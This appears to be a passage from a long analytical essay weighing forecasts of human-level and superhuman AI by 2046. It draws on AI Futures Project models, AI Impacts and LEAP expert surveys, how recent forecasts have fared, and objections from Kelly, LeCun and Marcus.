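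The hardest part is estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The group originally based this estimate on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers) as alternatives. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three.

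They explain the uplift method, their favourite, with a simple formula. If uplift is now *u*, its excess over 1 doubles every *d* months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, then the wait in months is

*t* = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's best guesses were *u* = 2, *d* = 5 and *U* = 20. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, ending in May 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.2, the top of METR's range for developers, the date would be about May 2029. If the uplift were 2 but the doubling time were ten months, the date would be early 2030.

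Kokotajlo's doubling time comes partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The authors accept that employees probably exaggerate, but reply that exaggeration by a constant factor would not affect the doubling time. If staff always reported twice the true excess over 1, the true excess would still have grown twelvefold. The reply fails if staff became more enthusiastic as the models improved. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months instead of the two that the raw answers imply.

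### How the forecast has moved

The group's dates have moved back and forth by years:

| Published | Main forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year |
| December 2025 | full automation of coding about three years later than in the group's previous model |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) |
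| November 2026 | SAR probably in 2027, and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

The April 2025 dates come from *AI 2027*, which presents its scenario as one plausible future, while the August dates are medians. The milestones also differ. SAR requires research judgement and comes after AC, so the latest change is larger than it looks. In August, Kokotajlo had the shortest timelines of the three and gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, every author thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

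METR's report was the main reason. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help (roughly, 1 plus 80% of an increase of 0.9, or 1.72). That speedup is five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. In December the group lengthened its timelines, mainly because it had come to expect less help from AI before coding was fully automatic. METR's finding suggests that this correction was a mistake.

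Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of SAR in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration, gave the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI has automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. These estimates agree fairly well but are not independent, because nearly all of them extrapolate from about the last year of progress at the same company.

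The full model gave the earliest date, a median of February 2027, when the authors kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most favourable to fast progress, fewer than 4% of the August simulations had AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. The low probability of that result is a reason to doubt the model, including the dates from its most extreme runs. The authors looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion, and they treat the February date as one estimate among several.

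METR's figure is also uncertain, so a forecaster who found it very surprising should move their own estimate only part of the way towards it. If progress were 1.3 times as fast overall, near the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would be making progress only 1.24 times as fast.

Exponential growth magnifies small errors like these. One version of the November forecast assumes that AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November. The excess over 1 would then be doubling every 3.3 months, and on that trend AI would make progress ten times as fast by about November 2027. But nobody can yet measure the speed-up well enough to tell 1.2 from 1.4. If the true figure for May was 1.4, the excess is doubling about every seven months, and the same trend reaches ten times in early 2029.

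Another forecaster using the same ideas got a later date. In February 2026, before METR had examined Anthropic, Kwa published a version of the model with only eight adjustable numbers. It projected that AI research would be 99% automated in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

Zvi Mowshowitz reacted more calmly to METR's report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he changed his forecast only slightly because he had already expected something similar. He thinks extending the trend puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he lists reasons it might not happen. The estimates could be wrong, research could meet a bottleneck, the results could matter less than expected, or governments or the companies themselves could stop the work. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that neither governments nor the companies will stop it.

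These shifts in the forecasts matter less for a prediction about 2046. All the group's central dates since April 2025 are at least ten years earlier than that, so they would still fall before 2046 if they were off by three or four years. In the August forecasts, however, Halstead gave a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would not arrive until after January 2050, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

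## What surveys and forecasting panels expect, and how past forecasts have fared

Larger groups of researchers and forecasters expect AI to match people later than the AI Futures Project does, typically in the 2040s or 2050s. Their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the past two years, AI has progressed faster than most of them expected.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, from December 2024, whose results were not published until September 2026. The project invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it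 had invited by mistake.

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They also judge only whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone uses them. The date at which the combined forecast reaches 50% has moved a long way:

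| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Nine in ten people did not reply, so those who did could be unusual. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the project tries to limit this by paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the topic vaguely, so that people with strong opinions about AI risk have no special reason to take part. The project also compared those who replied in 2023 with those who did not. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely as average to reply, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that this group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. A more representative sample would therefore probably give a slightly earlier date.

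Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because AI Impacts finds people to survey through conferences where those companies now publish less. Company staff tend to expect faster progress than academics do.

### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts also asks when "full automation of labor" will be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 survey the 50% date for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. The dates for tasks and occupations seem inconsistent, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

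*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that AI Impacts put the two questions to different researchers. It assigned the questions at random, and two random groups of several hundred researchers should have much the same views, so nearly all of the gap between the dates must come from the difference between the questions.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations get different answers, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that they think will be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may remind them of difficulties that they would not consider when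 reading the phrase "every task". Some may also associate occupations with physical work or, despite the instructions, estimate when employers will actually replace people.

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a date or a probability. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the year by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it happens within a given number of years. In 2023, the first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, while the second group's reached it in 34. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two groups equally.

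*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives raw answers from the 2023 AI Impacts survey that can be compared at a single date, 2043. When AI Impacts asked when HLMI would become as likely as not, the median answer was 20 years away, or a 50% chance by 2043. When it asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median was 30%. The median chance that machines could do every occupation within 20 years was 2%.

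Most AI researchers evidently have no settled date in mind but work one out when asked, and the wording of the question influences their answer. Adamczewski's own summary combines the two milestones and uses the median respondent instead of the average. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. But a quarter of respondents put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

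Some researchers think such surveys should not ask for predictions. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed 4,260 AI researchers about their concerns. They object that AI Impacts treats its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that a combined probability hides how uncertain and divided the respondents are. Grace does not claim that the forecasts are reliable, but replies in the *FAQ* that any policy on AI already depends on somebody's guess about the future, so it is better to know what well-informed people guess.

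AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so the changes between rounds are more informative than any one date. The date for occupations moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. Whatever makes that question produce late answers was presumably present each time, so the shift probably reflects a real change in opinion.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute also surveys the public. It asked about AGI in the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

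The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives a stricter definition, which requires AI to exceed top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

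The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The headline date of 2050 depends on that assumption. Without it, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (80% of 50%), and it does not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The year 2046 is seven elevenths of the way from 2039 to 2050. If the probability rises in a straight line between those dates, the chance of AGI by 2046 is

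0.80 × (0.25 + 7/11 × 0.25) ≈ 0.80 × 0.41 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. For superforecasters, the medians were an 80% chance before 2100 and a conditional date of 2047, which imply a 40% chance by 2047.

These figures are rough because the expert who gives the median probability may not be the one who gives the median date. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 100%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2046, if it comes at all, at 10%, 90% and 40%. Multiplying the medians gives 80% × 40% = 32%. But the experts' own chances for 2046 are 10%, 72% and 12%, so the median is 12%. Multiplying the medians would give the right answer if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions. The error is probably much smaller in practice, because people who are surer that AGI will come also tend to expect it sooner.

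The institute asked whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than directly asking whether it would exist. This gives a clear way to settle the question but may produce later dates. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045.

Critics had objected to similar wording in an earlier wave. The institute had described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually say that events most resembled each one. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the institute presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was sure that progress would be slower, and who expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario anyway, would have given the same answer. The institute accepted the point and changed its report. The AGI question does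 not have this fault, because experts give the probability of a majority rather than the expected share of the panel.

Panellists also predicted METR's time horizons. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which moved on to catastrophes, cybercrime and other harms.

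HLMI is in most respects harder to achieve than the panel's AGI, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. But AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI eight years earlier than the panel's conditional date for AGI, even though they answered more than a year before the panel. A gap this large between two groups of experts may have more to do with the questions and who answered them than with AI.

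### The Cybernews poll and the views of AI companies' staff

The technology publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. It described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. These three groups add up to 66% of respondents. Another 3.9% considered AGI impossible.

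The same people were less sure how it would happen. Of them, 52.4% thought a fundamental breakthrough would be necessary, while 19.4% thought existing methods were enough. Since 66% and 52.4% add up to 118.4%, at least 18% must have given both answers. Those people either expect the breakthrough very soon or did not compare their two answers. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

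The poll is weak evidence. Even if the 103 people were a random sample, the margin of error on the 22.3% would be about eight percentage points either way, and an online poll may well attract people with strong opinions. Cybernews counted anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI, even if the paper had not been peer reviewed. Its definition of AGI is also loose enough that today's best models satisfy it on a generous reading. The poll does suggest that researchers now disagree about whether AGI already exists.

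People who work at AI companies expect much faster progress in AI than outsiders do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports a similar divide among researchers. In its 25 interviews, from August and September 2025, academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the leading companies did.

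Staff at the AI companies see unreleased models and internal results, and similar access changed the minds of most of the METR staff who examined Anthropic. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and many employees own shares in one. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research on other technologies in which the people closest to the work were the least certain about it, whereas Anthropic's staff seem to be among the most certain.

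### From matching people to far surpassing them

Nearly all of these questions are about AI that matches or slightly exceeds people. The claim about 2046 requires AI far more intelligent than people, so a forecast for HLMI or AGI is closer to an upper limit on the claim's probability than to an estimate of it.

AI Impacts has asked researchers how long AI would take to go from human level to far above it. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance that it would be 30 years after. In 2016 the figures were 10% and 50%. Researchers now expect human-level AI almost two decades earlier than they did before, but they expect the step from there to far more capable AI to take about as long.

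Combining the two sets of answers gives roughly a 14% chance that AI will be vastly better than people by 2046. In the 2023 survey, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047. The estimate assumes that the chance of vastly superhuman AI then rises in a straight line from 10% two years after HLMI to 60% after 30 years. By 2046, that chance would be about 37% if HLMI arrived in 2029, but only about 20% if it arrived in 2038. Averaging over the possible arrival dates, weighted by their probability, gives the 14%. Using the dates for full automation of occupations instead would give only about 4%. The 2024 survey's earlier dates would raise both estimates somewhat.

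Respondents were less cautious about the idea that AI could accelerate research. The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey thought it about as likely as not that a particular argument was broadly correct, namely that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But the median chance given to explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence was only 20%. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, cites a model in which superintelligence follows a superhuman AI researcher in about a year.

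The LEAP panel rated AI's likely impact on society using the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching Level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. An impact of that size would probably require AI well beyond human ability, though the scale measures AI's effect on society, not its intelligence.

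Cybernews asked directly about superintelligence, defining it as AI considerably better than the best human experts across many intellectual fields. Of the respondents, 20.6% said it might arrive in six to ten years, and 12.7% said it might take more than 25. Another 5.9%, or about six people, said it already existed, which shows that some respondents read the definition loosely.

### How recent forecasts have fared

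In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, against what happened. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and is a member of the LEAP panel.

| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
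| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| An 80% time horizon of about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | most of the panel | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | AI researchers | September 2026 |

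FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd expected faster progress on both than most of the panel did, but AI still improved much faster than he predicted. His FrontierMath forecast for 2030 was 97%, and AI came within three percentage points of that more than three years early. He thinks his mistake was assuming that the faster progress that began in 2024 might not last. He now ranks company leaders and the AI Futures Project among the most accurate forecasters, and ranks superforecasters among the least accurate, despite their good record on geopolitics.

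Even a forecast from this spring went out of date quickly. When the eighth LEAP wave opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tests was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the wave had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The largest error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven less than two years later, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and Gary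 Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

The survey dates for mathematics were strange even at the time. In 2023 the forecast for solving a problem of this kind was 2050, three years after HLMI. In the 2024 survey the gap was 12 years, so researchers as a group expected machines to do every task better than human workers more than a decade before they solved a kind of problem that human mathematicians occasionally solve. Some respondents may have thought that such problems lie outside ordinary human work. A simpler explanation is that respondents considered each question separately, as they seem to have done with tasks and occupations.

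The LEAP panel did better on mathematics. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The result came 14 years before that date, but the median expert had considered it more likely than not.

At least one forecast has been too fast. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. At that speed, superintelligence would arrive 36 to 46 months after the scenario's publication instead of 32, between spring 2028 and early 2029. Revenue, however, grew faster than predicted. The scenario said the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But only the early part of *AI 2027* can be checked so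 far, and its most dramatic predictions are about what happens after AI takes over AI research.

The project's staff also did well in AI Digest's survey of predictions for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses. Three of them finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their worst errors were on benchmarks for fixing software bugs and for machine learning research, where they expected more progress than AI made. People with very short timelines can therefore be better forecasters than most and still tend to overestimate how fast AI will progress.

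Company leaders also tend to predict things too early, but Todd thinks only slightly. He suggests reading their forecasts of six months as six to 18 months. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Fourteen months later, AI was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's own code. Other statements by company leaders are too vague to score, such as a prediction that powerful AI "could" arrive as early as 2026, which no outcome would prove wrong.

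Todd's comparison has a limitation that is hard to avoid, because forecasts that anyone can score after 18 months are mostly about benchmarks and revenue, which AI companies work hard to raise. Most forecasters, including Todd, underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tests but correctly expected it to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

### How forecasts over decades have fared

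In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a collection of predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Experts' dates were hard to distinguish from those of non-experts, and equally hard to distinguish from those in predictions that had already failed. Whenever people made their predictions, they tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. A date about twenty years away suits forecasters because it is close enough to excite people, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone checks it.

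Good's forecast was too early, and Vinge's will be too unless it comes true by 2030. So forecasters have tended to overestimate progress over decades, although recently they have tended to underestimate it over months.

The claim about 2046 also places superhuman AI about twenty years ahead, which is a reason for suspicion. But if AI Impacts' respondents had merely been repeating the habit of placing it about twenty years ahead, HLMI would have stayed roughly the same number of years away. The 2016 survey's date of 2061 was 37 years away in 2024, but the survey put HLMI 18 years away by then, so the expected date has moved much earlier.

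### How far recent errors should change a forecast for 2046

Suppose that the LEAP experts have the right picture of how much progress AGI requires but the wrong idea of its speed. If progress turns out to be 1.5 times as fast as they assume, the 20 years to 2046 will contain as much of it as they expected in 30 years, by 2056. Reading off their probability for 2056 instead of 2046 gives a corrected chance of AGI by 2046:

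| Actual pace compared with what the experts assume | Progress by 2046 is what they expected by | Implied chance of AGI by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times | 2040 | 22% |
| the same | 2046 | 33% |
| 1.5 times | 2056 | 48% |
| twice | 2066 | 61% |

We can't tell from the recent record which row to use. Progress on the famous mathematics problem was about 17 times as fast as researchers had expected, but overall progress was only 0.7 to 0.9 times as fast as *AI 2027* projected. Applying the factor of 17 to the experts' conditional date of 2050 would put AGI in late 2027, but one kind of task is too little evidence for that date.

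These errors are also closer to a single surprise than to four or five separate ones. FrontierMath scores, programming contest results, time horizons and revenue all rose faster than expected partly because the same models were better than expected. A forecaster who assumed that progress would return to its slower pace from before 2024 would have underestimated all of them.

By the panel's definition, AGI must also outperform strong professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the job that is hardest for AI. Unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, is weak evidence of similar progress in jobs where nobody can tell for years whether a decision was good.

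Some upward correction is still reasonable. Among those who answered both the first and eighth waves, experts' average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level scale, while superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The eighth wave also closed before September's results in mathematics and METR's November report on Anthropic. A moderate adjustment would raise the chance of AGI by 2046 from about one third to perhaps 40–45%. Raising it to 61% would mean assuming, from less than two years of evidence, that the experts will be wrong about the pace by a factor of two for the next twenty years.

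## The case that it is unlikely by 2046, or that the question is badly posed

A 40–45% chance of AGI by 2046 means AGI is more likely to come later or never. The writer Kevin Kelly doubts that "smarter than humans" means anything. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Richard Sutton think today's models lack something essential, though they disagree about what it is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but they think this will take decades and won't produce anything they would call superintelligence.

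### Kelly: intelligence has no ladder

People often picture intelligence as a ladder, with ants near the bottom, humans higher up and future machines above us. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) discusses how Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil use this picture. Kurzweil places narrow AI below people even when it beats them at its one task, because people can do many other things.

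In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kelly argues that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less capable in other ways. Minds are bundles of many separate abilities, so Kelly expects machines to be different from us rather than above us. They will beat us at many things, but "no one entity will do all we do better". Similarly, after 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun and outlift anyone, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

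This is a good argument against an IQ of 10,000 or any other single number, but it doesn't show that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a direct reply to Kelly, uses the example of baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, and the post's author is far worse than every major-league centre fielder at all of them. Nobody has to decide how much throwing counts to see who is better. In general, suppose a machine has abilities a₁, …, a_k and a person has b₁, …, b_k. If every aᵢ is greater than the matching bᵢ, then

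Σ wᵢaᵢ > Σ wᵢbᵢ

for any positive weights wᵢ, so the machine comes out ahead however we value the different abilities.

One reader of the post objected that we know which skills playing centre field requires, but not which skills intelligence requires. We might therefore test a machine on everything we could think of and still miss an ability in which people do better. This is a real difficulty, but it shrinks with each new ability we test.

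The more separate abilities intelligence involves, the harder it is for a machine to surpass people at all of them. A machine with a 99% chance of beating people at each of 100 independent abilities would have only a 37% chance of beating them at all 100. But superintelligence means being much better at *virtually* all mental tasks, and the same machine would have a better than 99.9% chance of beating people at 95 or more. If abilities tend to improve together, the chance of beating people at all 100 would also be higher.

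Kelly's best reason for doubting that one machine could be best at everything is that engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, none of them very well. But trade-offs limit what a designer can do with given resources, and machines and people don't have the same resources. A modern phone takes better pictures than the ordinary digital cameras of 1999 and has better maps than that year's navigation devices, although a specialised camera made today still beats it. A large enough general machine could likewise beat people at everything while losing to specialised machines. Even if Kelly is right that no single machine will beat people at everything, a group of specialised machines might do so together.

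Kelly also found no evidence in 2017 that AI was improving exponentially. Spending and computing power were growing exponentially, but AIs were "not getting twice as smart every 3 years, or even every 10". Kurzweil told him that each new level of ability took exponentially more effort, so ability would rise one level at a time. METR's time horizons have since grown exponentially, but they measure the length of tasks rather than intelligence. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by a fairly steady number of points a year, much as Kurzweil described.

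Another of Kelly's objections has held up better. He rejected "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that cells take time to grow, and that physicists 1,000 times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. The great AI results of 2026 came mostly in mathematics, which doesn't depend on slow physical experiments. Kelly accepted that he could be wrong about all of this and put the chance of superhuman AI above zero. He compared it to an asteroid strike, a risk that is worth some preparation but shouldn't dominate policy.

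### LeCun: no model of the physical world

LeCun helped invent the neural networks that now recognise images and was Meta's chief AI scientist. In May 2025 he predicted that companies would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records. He wanted systems that learn how the world works from their senses, remember consistently, plan, reason and are controllable by design.

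The central item is what he calls a world model. It takes the present state of the world, *s*, and a possible action, *a*, and predicts the next state:

*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*).

A system with a good *f* can try out long series of actions inside the model and then carry out the one that ends nearest to its goal. At a talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that building such systems would mean training them on video, sound and scientific data, not just large amounts of text.

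Predicting every pixel of a video would be hopeless, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's proposed design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), avoids this by predicting a summary instead. A network *E* turns the present scene *x* and the later scene *y* into short lists of numbers, and a second network *P* predicts the later list from the earlier one. Training reduces the error

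‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖².

*E* can leave out the leaves and keep the position of the car. But it could also make the error zero by producing the same list for every scene, so designers have to add a rule that forces different scenes to get different lists.

Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* sets out the calculation LeCun uses to support the case for video. A large language model might train on 20 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes of text, which would take one person several hundred thousand years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds this to 100. A small child has therefore taken in more data than the model.

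The calculation shows that text is not the only rich source of data, but it provides little evidence of how much intelligence depends on video. Most of each video frame repeats the one before, while people wrote the text to pass on what they had already worked out. People who are blind from birth also grow up with normal intelligence, although they miss nearly all of those 115 terabytes.

Language models have since done several things on LeCun's list. They now prove famous conjectures, which takes reasoning in any ordinary sense of the word, and they work as agents that plan over many steps. His literal prediction, about scaling alone, is hard to score because companies also added reinforcement learning, tools and long step-by-step reasoning. The prediction has been wrong so far if it is taken to mean that systems built on language models would soon stop improving.

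Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that LeCun still maintained in Paris in September 2026 that LLMs were not a viable route to humanlike intelligence. In July he had accepted that they can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless" for signals such as video from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). When the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still have no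 level-5 car, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere a person could.

Someone answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is fair, since a learner driver already knows how objects move and roughly what pedestrians will do. But 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, and a billion hours of driving data is 10,000 times as much. The answer also fits LeCun's explanation that those years gave the teenager a model of the world. Another person pointed to the driverless taxis that already carry paying passengers. They are good evidence that machines can drive well, but they operate only in chosen areas, so they are not level 5.

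The gap between AI's abilities in mathematics and in robotics is therefore real, but it may not matter for the claim about 2046, which is about mental tasks. A machine could be superintelligent at those and still be unable to load a dishwasher. LeCun thinks understanding the physical world is a basic part of intelligence, so a system without it should eventually fail at mental tasks too. So far, models have progressed much further without it than one would expect if he were right.

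LeCun also thinks human-level machines are possible, but Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes him as saying "absolutely no" when asked whether today's models will reach human-level intelligence. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models, so he gains if investors lose faith in LLMs. Gamble's firm is one of AMI's investors. If AMI or somebody else makes world models work within twenty years, LeCun could be right about LLMs and the claim could still come true.

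### Marcus: unreliable models and hidden rules

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough by themselves. They learn what is plausible rather than what is true, so some of their output is made up, and they can fail on cases unlike their training data. In his March 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he proposed combining neural networks with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. Researchers call the combination neurosymbolic AI.

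He now says that companies have taken his advice without admitting it. In an interview published on 7 November 2026, which Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) discusses, he dates the change to late 2023, when companies began to surround their models with conventional software. He thinks they keep quiet out of pride and because a simple story raises more money. Amodei, for instance, repeated in February 2026 that clever new methods matter less than computing power, data and the length of training.

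The software around a model, known as a harness, runs the tools the model calls and controls what information it gets back. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code in the harness of its programming assistant, Claude Code. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of this code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, and the process repeats.

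That figure counts only the harness and leaves out the model, so it supports Marcus less than it seems to. Infobae also describes how the harness differs from older symbolic AI. The expert systems of the 1980s contained a specialist's knowledge in the form of rules, while a modern harness handles permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject, which the model supplies. If this counts as neurosymbolic AI, then Marcus was right that rules would help, but his "wall" is no longer an obstacle to the systems people use. The claim about 2046 does not require a machine to be a pure neural network.

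Marcus's record on specific forecasts is mixed. He was wrong to dismiss Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, but he has done better against Musk. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against it. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says he offered the same bet again and Musk never replied.

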